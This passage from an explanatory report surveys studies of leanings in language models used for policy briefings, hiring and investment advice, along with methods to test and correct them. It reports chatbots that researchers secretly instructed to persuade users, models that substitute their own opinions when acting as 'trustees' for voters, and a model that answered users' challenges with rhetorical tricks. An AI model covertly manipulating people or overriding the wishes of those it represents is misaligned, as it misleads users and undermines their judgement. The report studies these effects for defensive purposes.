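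The form also included education, justice and the environment, which the reference shares leave out. The Spanish budget in the prompt was $390 billion, about what the country spends on social protection, but the models had to fund schools from it as well. They gave the five areas in the table only about 60% of the money, compared with 86.5% in the reference budget. Within these five areas, health gets 31% from the models and 32% in the reference, and family gets about 10% in both. Pensions still get much less from the models than in the reference, 26% against 49%, and housing and employment still get far more.

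A government may want to change its priorities, so even a real difference from current spending isn't an error. But pensions are mostly commitments to people who have already paid in. Spain spends about 12.6% of GDP on them, and GPT-4o's budget would have covered roughly a sixth of that. An official would notice a gap that large at once, but could much more easily miss a shift of two or three percentage points from pensions to housing in a briefing.

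The answers also varied between runs of the same model. DeepSeek's allocation to health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% of the budget. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for Spain and Germany, although the prompts described different problems in each country. Claude adjusted its budget, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

### What voters want and what is good for them

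Ministers sometimes ask what the public wants and sometimes what would benefit it most. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a *delegate* and one who uses their own judgement of voters' interests a *trustee*. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a model's own opinions enter its answers in each role.

GPT-4o invented 100 American voters with varied backgrounds. Four models then cast votes for them on 15 policies, ten of them contested and five with broad agreement among experts. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how much the person would benefit from each outcome in the short and the long term. In the simpler of two versions, a formula combined the estimates:

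Benefit = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Here α is the weight on the short term. Suppose a model rates two policies for a driver. A fuel tax cut gets 70 in the short term and 40 in the long term, while keeping the tax gets 50 in the short term and 55 in the long term. The cut wins by 64 to 51 when α is 0.8, but keeping the tax wins by 54 to 46 when α is 0.2. The researchers set α, and the model supplied the ratings.

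The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, with no voter to represent. On the contested policies, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own view 57% of the time when it acted as a delegate and 72% when it acted as a trustee that gave most weight to the long term. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 63% to 83%. Average support for more immigration, which the models favoured, rose from 59% in the delegate role to 92% in the trustee role.

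The change was largest for voters who disagreed with the models. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the models' own views 19% of the time under the delegate role and nearly 62% under the trustee role. For Democrats, the match rate fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The rate rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

On the five policies where experts broadly agree, such as vaccination and free trade, trustee votes usually moved closer to the experts' views. Fulay and colleagues present this as a benefit of the trustee role. But the models' own views matched the experts' on all five, so the test can't show whether a model follows the evidence or its own opinion. Finding out would require a policy on which a model disagrees with the experts.

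The voters were invented, so nobody can ask them whether the delegate votes were right or whether the trustee votes would have served them better. Some of the contested policies might benefit people who oppose them. But the study shows that a small change in a request can alter the answer. An official who asks what would be best for low-income residents in the long run is asking for the model's judgement, and shouldn't present the answer as evidence of what those residents want.

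### Votes on real proposals

The models in that study mostly took liberal positions on contested policies, as models have on many political questionnaires. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to one such questionnaire with their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. On the questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views, the models agreed most with left-wing parties. For each referendum, the models read the government's official summary and voted yes or no. Five of the eight models that answered agreed most often with the party called The Centre.

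This is evidence against assuming that a model with left-leaning opinions will give left-leaning advice on a specific bill. However, the models may have memorized the results. The prompts gave the title and date of each vote, and GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 47 of the 48, including 12 of the 13 in which that side got 55% or less. That would be hard to do from political principles alone. Centre parties are usually on the winning side in Swiss referendums, so a model that had memorized the results would look centrist whatever its priorities. Referendums held after a model's training ended would be a better test.

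Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large instead tended to vote no, in 45 and 40 of the 48 referendums respectively, and they rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler interprets this as a dislike of change, but a preference for the word "no" could produce the same votes. To distinguish the two explanations, a tester would need to reword some proposals so that "no" meant change. If Barmettler is right, these models could favor doing nothing whenever an options paper includes it, without leaning left or right.

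### Who wrote the text

Policy staff also use models to judge documents, such as submissions from companies, campaigners and foreign governments. A paired test can show whether a model's judgement depends on who is named as the author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 disputed topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no author given and nine times with different authors, which produced 192,000 ratings.

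When the prompt gave no author for the statements, average agreement was above 90%. Agreement fell for all four models when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". It fell most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, by about 6 points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

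One example suggests why DeepSeek's ratings fell so far. The model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that someone from China should be expected to support the Chinese government's position. The second rating therefore depended on whether the opinion suited the author rather than on the argument. A ministry that used the model to sort submissions could miss dissidents' views, which may be the most informative.

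The bias against Chinese authors had exceptions. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about 1 point more with statements attributed to a Chinese person, and slightly less with those attributed to an American. The high starting scores also limit what the test can show, because a rating above 90% has much more room to fall than to rise. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, most of the models also gave slightly lower scores to texts attributed to another AI. That could matter in public consultations, where many people now use a chatbot to write their responses.

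### Who supports the policy

A foreign government's support can change a model's rating of a policy in a similar way. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared platform for reporting cyberattacks. Only the name of the supporter changed. Each cell in the table shows the average score when the model gave only a number, followed by the average when it also had to give a short reason.

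| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

A supporter's identity can be relevant evidence. If China or Russia backs a platform on which countries report their security weaknesses, an analyst should ask who will have access to the reports. Claude Sonnet's scores are partly consistent with this security concern. When Sonnet gave only a number, Russian support lowered its score by 1 point for the customs platform and by about 29 for the cyberattack platform. Russian support lowered Gemini's score for the customs platform by 48.5 points. Security concerns seem less likely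 to explain such a large drop for a system meant to reduce paperwork at borders.

Asking the models for a reason changed their scores. DeepSeek gave policies similar scores whoever backed them when it gave only a number, but when it also had to give a reason, it scored Russian-backed policies 27 points below American-backed ones. Gemini became less severe towards China and Russia when asked for a reason. An official who asks a model for an explanation may therefore get a different judgement from the one it would have given without explaining.

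The experiment was small, with two policies and ten runs for each combination. It also had no version without a supporter, so it can't show whether American and European support raised the scores or Chinese and Russian support lowered them. Testing proposals where the supporter hardly matters, such as a common design for road signs, would help separate concern about risk from general distrust of certain governments. Chupilkin accepts that some of the distrust may be justified, but he objects that a model can include it without being asked and without showing how much it counted.

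### Have governments checked for a lean?

It is hard to find published examples of governments testing their own policy tools for political bias or skewed priorities, though departments may have run such tests without publishing them. US federal rules call for neutral models, but those rules don't show how the models behave in an agency's own work.

The closest published tests are of British tools that sort responses to public consultations. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools, describes a test of its tool Consult on a consultation about health and disability benefits. Consult identifies common themes in the responses, then labels each response with the themes it contains. In the main phase, reviewers checked the labels on 70,738 responses and left 73% of them unchanged. To look for bias, the team compared accuracy between respondents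 who reported a disability or health condition and those who didn't, and found no meaningful difference.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, published in December 2025, similarly defined bias as lower accuracy for people with certain legally protected characteristics. This check is worthwhile, but a tool can be equally accurate for disabled and non-disabled people and still understate opposition to a reform in both groups.

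Guidance for policymakers has the same gap. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) advises officials to identify the groups and perspectives that a model under-represents, look for them elsewhere, and check facts against original sources. None of this would reveal that a model gives unemployment five times the weight of growth, because that weighting doesn't leave out a group or misstate a fact.

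The Consult evaluation's data could support a more direct test. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels that the tool had missed and removed 6,498 that it had wrongly applied. If the missed themes were mostly criticisms of the benefit reform and the wrongly applied ones were mostly expressions of support, the tool would have made the public look more favourable to the policy than it was. An analyst could check this by marking each theme as supportive, critical or neutral and counting the additions and removals in each group.

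## Do the people who use the output correct for its lean?

Reviewers of the British consultation tool left 73% of its labels unchanged. That figure alone doesn't show whether those labels were all right or the reviewers missed some mistakes. Human review is also common in hiring. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

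### Why a reviewer can miss a lean

People tend to adjust too little from the first figure they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose a credit analyst working alone would expect losses of 4% on a group of loans. If she reads a model's estimate of 2% first, she may raise it to 3% and believe she has corrected it, although half the gap remains.

Omissions, such as those in the summaries of company filings, are hard to spot without reading the original, and users often don't have time to do that. A recruiter with an hour to review 200 files, for example, has an average of 18 seconds for each.

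A tool that is usually right can also make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes earlier research on this effect, which the researcher called "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

Questioning the model may not help much. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. When they challenged an analysis, the model added more appeals to logic, credibility and emotion instead of reconsidering. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, it also produced large amounts of data that nobody had requested. The critic Stephen Downes points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that the task had a correct answer.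 If it had none, defending the analysis was not clearly a fault. A model that accepted every objection would be no better as a check, because it would agree even when the reviewer was wrong.

### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, measured how closely people follow biased hiring advice. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform and gave them vacancies in 16 occupations. Half were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

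In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two of the men were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who rejected him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants did one round without advice and three with it. The researchers simulated the advice, which let them control its bias. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows how often the advice favoured White candidates and the estimated chance that participants chose mostly White candidates.

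| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, towards other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
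| Severe, towards other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from it. They resisted severe bias only a little. The advice had this effect whichever direction it was biased in, including on people who chose fairly evenly without it.

The four candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore shows that a biased tool can settle close decisions, but not that people would choose a weak candidate over a strong one because a model recommended him. Most participants weren't professional recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

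Having a low opinion of the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. When the advice recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated it as poor were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without advice. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4% when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49% when it contradicted them. People may guard mainly against the biases they expect, so an official who watches for racial stereotypes might not notice that a briefing gives unemployment too much weight.

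Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. Taking the test first was associated with a shift of about 13% towards candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about race and status. Wilson and colleagues describe this as a trend, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift depended on the status of the job, and they report no sign that the test made people rely less on the advice. If the advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, the same shift would add to the bias.

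### What professionals do

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission ran a similar test with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "fair" statistical model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men.

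The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Participants were equally likely to follow either model, so the warning seems to have made little difference. They may not have relied heavily on either, since EU Policy Lab (2024) reported in an earlier account of the project that they "largely ignored AI advice".

Participants may have had good reason to follow the generic model, since their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed and the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one in the researchers' tests. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. A reviewer may therefore notice a lean and leave it in place because it appears to serve the employer.

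Records from actual recruitment are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Matching software (not a chatbot) suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could use or skip the list, and could also search the database themselves.

If recruiters who used the list had contacted only its top candidates, women in the database would have been 71% as likely as men to be contacted. In practice, women were 79% as likely as men to be contacted from the list, and 85% as likely when the recruiters' own later searches were included. When recruiters skipped the list, women were 81% as likely as men to be contacted.

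These ratios compare women with men across the whole database, so they could be low partly because many vacancies were in fields with few women. The mix of vacancies can't easily explain the rise from 71% to 79%, because both figures cover the same vacancies. The comparison with recruiters who skipped the list is weaker, because they chose when to skip it and may have done so for different kinds of job.

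These recruiters corrected more than the participants in the résumé experiment, possibly because they viewed 106 CVs per vacancy on average, had their own search tool and didn't see candidates' names or photos. The gender balance improved at each step, from viewing a CV to opening it to contacting the candidate. Review may work better when the reviewer can find alternatives that the software didn't suggest.

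### Dividing a budget with a partisan model

Dividing a budget leaves more room for compromise than choosing a candidate. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant sent a plan to a chatbot, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final plan.

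All the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, while a third was neutral. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7. They gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and welfare by 3.4, mostly by cutting safety. Both groups moved about 8 points of the budget after sending the chatbot an average of five messages.

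The partisan versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version focused more on security and the liberal one more on fairness and equality. A reviewer who checked every sentence for accuracy could miss this kind of bias.

Of the participants who had a partisan chatbot, 54% recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the decisions of these participants and those of people who hadn't noticed, but the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from noticing. A person can recognise a lean without knowing how large it is. An official who suspects that a draft gives too little to pensions still has to decide whether to add two points or five.

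Knowing about AI may help a little. In a separate task, Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted their views less on one type of political topic. In the budget task, knowledge of AI made a difference in only two of eight comparisons, and only at a looser standard of significance than usual. About one such result would be expected by chance. Participants rated their own knowledge, and people who rate it highly may differ in other ways.

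### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

These experiments showed people the biased output directly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a less direct approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service using versions of DeepSeek and Claude, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

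The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on a broader measure of attitudes was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved support by 21 percentage points and attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

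Lack of exposure explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw it mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the arguments. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one, and passing remarks seem to persuade far less than a sustained argument.

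### From citizens' opinions to professional judgement

An analyst who asks for a research note gets the model's treatment of the company every time, so the low exposure that limited the covert chatbot doesn't apply. In a side test closer to assigned work, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to either present the topic favourably or give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10.

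Even there, someone had told the chatbot to take a side. The leans in ordinary business use mostly arise without such an instruction and may be much less persuasive. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans talk with various models for three minutes about policies on subjects such as taxes and policing. For each subject, the researchers chose models whose survey answers leaned furthest to the left or right. Models told to argue a side moved people's positions by over 10 percentage points more than models without such instructions. The models without instructions had no detectable effect, and the result ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

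This is good evidence that a model's default political lean doesn't change many minds in a short conversation. But a lean can enter a professional document without changing anyone's mind, as may have happened in the analysts' reports that contained AI-written text. An official may keep her own view of pensions and still forward a briefing that hardly mentions them. In the résumé experiment, participants received only yes-or-no recommendations, yet their choices followed the bias in them.

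Studies of opinion therefore probably understate how much of a model's lean ends up in finished work, though the résumé experiment may overstate it for decisions where one option is clearly better. Professionals should also be more careful than study volunteers because they have relevant knowledge and reputations to protect. These advantages probably help most where results soon expose mistakes.

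### One biased adviser and one model everywhere

A biased human adviser affects one firm, and advisers elsewhere may err in the other direction. A model used by many firms gives them all part of the same error, which averaging doesn't remove, as with the 40 analysts' forecasts above. When n firms make a forecast, the typical error of their average is:

Error of the average = √(shared error² + independent error² / n)

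Suppose 100 firms forecast the growth in demand for cement. Working separately, each typically misses by 5 percentage points. They then all adopt one model, which reduces each firm's typical error to 3 points, of which 2 points are shared. (The two parts combine as squares, so the independent part is about 2.2 points.)

| | Typical error of one firm | Shared part | Independent part | Typical error of the average |
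|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate methods | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| One model | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Every firm now forecasts better, but the average of their forecasts is four times worse. That average matters if cement makers use the general view of demand to decide how much to build, or if share prices reflect that view. No firm would discover the problem by checking its own record, because that record has improved.

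Human review helps only as far as it removes the error the firms share. If reviewers at all 100 firms removed half of it, the average would still be off by about 1 point, twice as much as before the firms adopted the model. If the reviewers anchor on the model's figure, they will tend to correct too little, and the errors they leave will be in the same direction, so those won't cancel out either.

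Yes-or-no decisions are different because sharing a model can change the consequences of mistakes without changing their average number. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a loan to a sound battery maker. On average, two banks refuse. If their errors are independent, the company will almost certainly find a lender, and its repayments will show that the other banks were wrong. If all 20 follow one model, there is a 90% chance that none refuses and a 10% chance that all do. If all refuse, the company gets no loan and no chance to prove them wrong by repaying it. Some job applicants were similarly rejected by every employer that used one vendor's software.

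Real firms fall between these extremes. They use different models, instructions and documents, and their staff may overrule the output. Models from different suppliers can still make similar errors, like the three that nearly always recommended buying the same shares. Human advisers share errors too, for example when they rely on the same credit ratings. The experiments on reliance observed people one at a time, so they didn't measure how much more alike different organisations' final decisions become when they use the same model.

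Democrats and Republicans normally lean in opposite directions, so a council with members of both parties has some protection against either party's priorities. In the budget experiment, members of both parties moved towards the lean of whichever model they were given. This gives some reason to expect that if every member of a council consulted the same model, their disagreements would offset less of its lean.

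## How can an organisation test for a lean and reduce it?

Reviewers often miss a lean or misjudge its size, so an organisation that wants to know about one has to measure it. The test should cover the whole set-up that staff use. A model's judgements can change with the task, the instructions and the documents in the prompt, so a general score for the model is not enough. Any organisation can run such a test, even if the law doesn't require an audit.

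### A procedure

1. Write down the decision and the criteria that should settle it. "Rank these candidates by fit" leaves the criteria to the model. "Invite anyone with three years' experience of managing a team, and ignore career gaps" gives the tester something to compare the output with. The record should also list details that ought to make no difference, such as a name.

2. Build the test cases from real work, such as old résumés, loan files or consultation responses with personal data removed. Include many close cases, because a lean rarely changes a clear one, and include failures. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers and found that only 1.2% mentioned the bias that comes from leaving out companies that failed or left the market.

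3. Run paired tests and balanced-evidence tests inside the task, with the usual instructions and documents. For the balanced tests, ask staff to rate the arguments on each side first, so that one side isn't simply better written. Run some cases twice without changing anything, to see how often the answer changes by chance. Kong and colleagues also suggest feeding in scrambled or irrelevant material. A confident recommendation in response to that is a warning sign, but the test only works if the model is free to answer "do not know".

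4. Put the same cases through several models. Where they disagree, look at the case by hand. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models learn from much of the same text and so tend to make the same mistakes, as Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, point out.

5. Check forecasts against outcomes, using only events from after the model's training text ended. Telling a model to ignore what happened later is not a reliable substitute. For a commercial model with undisclosed training text, the safest method is to store today's forecasts and score them when the results arrive.

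6. Keep the cases, prompts and outputs, and repeat the test whenever the model, the instructions or the document source changes. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good or bad news, using various prompts. The estimated link between the labels and later share returns changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the choice of model and prompt.

### A worked example

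Suppose a recruitment firm makes 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's. The model makes the same decision for both résumés in 920 pairs. In the other 80, it offers an interview only to the man in 55 pairs and only to the woman in 25. The interview rate is therefore 3 percentage points higher for men (30 in 1,000).

If the name had no consistent effect, the 80 changed decisions should split roughly 40 to 40. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split is from that:

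McNemar's statistic = (55 − 25)² / (55 + 25) = 900 / 80 = 11.25

If the model had no lean, chance would produce a value above 3.84 in about one test in 20, and a value of 11.25 or higher in fewer than one in 1,000. The firm can therefore rule out chance for practical purposes.

A smaller test could easily have missed this. With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 11 to 5 and the statistic only 2.25. The firm needs roughly 700 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a lean of this size. These should come from many résumés, since 700 pairs built from ten résumés would mostly repeat the same information. A firm that tests 20 details should expect about one to pass the 3.84 threshold by chance.

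The test doesn't show which decision was right in any of the 80 pairs, because it doesn't compare the decisions with the job's requirements. It also doesn't show why the decisions differed. The model might predict that men will perform better, or the name might affect its decisions in some other way. Other clues to gender, such as membership of a women's sports club, need separate tests.

A low score can also hide a problem. If the 80 decisions had split 40 to 40, the statistic would be zero even though the outcome changed with the name in 80 pairs. Running unchanged résumés twice shows how many decisions change at random. If 70 of 1,000 do, most of the 80 changes are random variation, which the firm could reduce by asking the model several times and taking the majority answer.

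### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Likely cause | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria or weights left unstated | State them in the prompt | Models may follow them only in part |
| Information gap | Add local or recent sources | A search may not find the right ones |
| Extending recent trends | Fine-tune on actual outcomes | Training can introduce new errors |
| Errors particular to one model | Compare or average several models | No help if all lean the same way |

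Stating the criteria in the prompt is the easiest remedy, but it has mixed results. In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, 1,000 invented business decisions. Each option listed its effects on shareholders, employees, consumers and society, and they inferred from the model's choices how much weight it gave each group. With no company described, employees got 38% of the weight and shareholders 34%. When the prompt described a profit-maximising company, the shareholders' share rose to 57%, but the employees' share also rose slightly, to 41%.

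In an article from Ivey Business School, Foster describes models that were told to maximise shareholder profit when choosing a wage. They avoided the lowest option, calling it unethical in their written reasoning, even though they had been told that employees would accept any of the options. Foster and Rawski found that training a model directly on a formula for the company's priorities worked better. But Foster warns that such training can change how the model treats people in unrelated tasks, and advises firms to keep the original version for comparison.

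A second experiment shows how much the result depends on the kind of decision. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated the weights behind an organisation's past decisions and a model's decisions on the same cases. They compared the two sets of weights using a similarity score, where 1 means identical proportions, 0 means no relation and a negative number means opposed weights. On 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights about fair trials, stating the court's weights in the prompt raised GPT-5.4-nano's score from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −0.06 to about 0.63. Scores barely changed for models that already matched the court closely.

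Stating the weights hardly helped on old German consumer credit decisions, and none of the five models scored above 0.21. This may be partly because the task was too hard for them, since their accuracy was close to a coin toss. Telling Grok 4.1 Fast how its decisions differed from past practice, including that it approved too few applicants, raised its approval rate from 37.5% to 99.5%.

The credit test also shows why a bank should look beyond accuracy. Before receiving any instructions about weights, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% of the same people, yet their accuracy differed by only about 4 points. Asking a model which factors it used can't replace estimating the weights from its decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases, which didn't match the estimated weights.

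When a lean comes from missing information, an organisation can reduce it by supplying that information. Adding Chinese news to the prompt closed the gap between ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's forecasts for Chinese companies, and a firm can try the same with local papers, court records or regulators' notices. To check that the model is using these sources and not its memory, Kong and colleagues suggest replacing the company's name in the prompt and leaving everything else unchanged. If the answer still includes facts about the original company that weren't in the documents, the model isn't relying only on those documents.

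A model's tendency to extend recent trends is harder to correct through prompting. In their April 2026 study of Qwen3-32B, Gao and colleagues first tried changing the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, an extra 10 percentage points in a stock's latest monthly return raised the model's forecast by 3.9 points. Telling the model it was a "sophisticated rational investor" increased the effect to 4.3 points. A paragraph that explained the bias and told the model to avoid it reduced the effect to 2.3 points.

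The researchers then fine-tuned the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, using a method that trains a small set of added settings and leaves the original ones unchanged. The whole process cost a few hundred dollars. In tests on returns from 2016 to 2024, the same extra 10 points lowered the tuned model's forecast by 1.2 points. The correlation between forecasts and actual returns changed from slightly negative to slightly positive.

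Fine-tuning overcorrected the model's trend-following. In the test period, an extra 10 points in the latest month was followed, on average, by a return only about 0.5 points lower, but the tuned model expected a reversal more than twice as large. Its average forecast also rose from 1.1% to 2.9% a month, while actual returns averaged 1.1%. A firm that tested only for trend-following would miss this added optimism.

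Using several models helps only with the errors they don't share. Averaging their answers leaves the shared error in place, as in the example of 100 firms forecasting demand for cement.

An organisation can correct a lean in totals and averages without knowing its cause. Suppose a model labels 60% of 5,000 consultation responses as supportive. Staff read a random sample of 250 and find 18 that the model wrongly marked as supportive and 8 supportive ones that it missed. The model overstated support by a net 10 responses in 250, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 56%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The 250 hand-read responses alone would have given a margin of about 6 points. In simulations by Ludwig and colleagues, 125 to 250 checked documents were enough for this kind of correction to bring substantial benefits. The correction doesn't identify which of the unread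 responses are mislabelled, so it is no use for decisions about individual people.

### Adjusting a single neuron

A more direct approach is to change the model's internal activity while it runs, which researchers call *steering*. *Your AI, On a Dial*, published in August 2026, applied it to the balanced-evidence test of investment advice. The researchers used five open models and 427 large American companies, and scored each model as follows:

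Score = (buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

Scores run from −1 for a model that always recommends selling to +1 for one that always recommends buying, with 0 for an even split. A *neuron* is one of the numbers a model computes as it processes each piece of text. The researchers looked for neurons where a small change shifted the choice between "buy" and "sell". They used some of the companies to work out how much to adjust each candidate to reach the target scores, then kept the neuron whose adjustments came closest to those targets on the other companies. The "dial" adds a fixed amount to that neuron throughout the task, without changing the prompt or the model's stored settings.

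In all five models, turning the dial moved the score steadily in one direction. The table compares the score after calibration to zero with the scores after three attempts to remove the lean by changing the prompt.

| Model | Unadjusted | Dial | Told about its lean | Role of neutral analyst | Company name removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.58 | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.27 | +0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.62 | −0.03 | −0.55 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
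| DeepSeek-R1 14B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.67 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.86 | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.03 | −0.03 | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.65 |

Gemma and Mistral needed no adjustment. Calibration changed 21% to 33% of decisions for the other three models. The prompts had much less predictable effects. Mistral had almost no lean at first, but it recommended buying every time when a prompt discussed its tendencies and asked it to weigh both sides evenly. A fairness instruction may therefore introduce a lean, which an organisation would miss if it didn't test again.

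The calibrated models still responded to evidence, moving towards buying about as quickly as before when the researchers raised the share of favourable arguments. Across seven tests of general and financial ability, no score fell by more than 1.6 percentage points, and none of the falls was statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

The dial also affected the model's research before the decision. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote search queries about a company's latest earnings call, chose four passages to open and then wrote a short memo. Compared with the unadjusted model, which strongly favoured buying, the calibrated one put 88% more emphasis on bad news in its queries, 41% more in the passages it opened and 74% more in the memo. A reviewer who checked the unadjusted model's memo against the passages it opened would therefore be relying on evidence that the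 same lean had helped to select.

Another experiment compared the dial with a written instruction to be pessimistic. The researchers set both to have the same effect on a short prompt, then lengthened the prompt from about 550 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by adding earnings calls from unrelated companies. The instruction gradually lost its effect, while the dial's effect stayed steady. The researchers tested only Qwen3-8B, and instructions may keep their effect better in larger models. Still, a firm that tests an instruction on one-page examples can't assume it will work on a 200-page prospectus.

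The method needs access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial models. It adjusts only the overall tendency to buy or sell, so it can't correct a preference for technology companies, for example. The setting also doesn't carry over between tasks. Qwen3-8B needed a setting of −11.4 for the simple choice and −34.4 for the search task. An update to the model may require a new setting or a different neuron.

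### Why zero is not the same as correct

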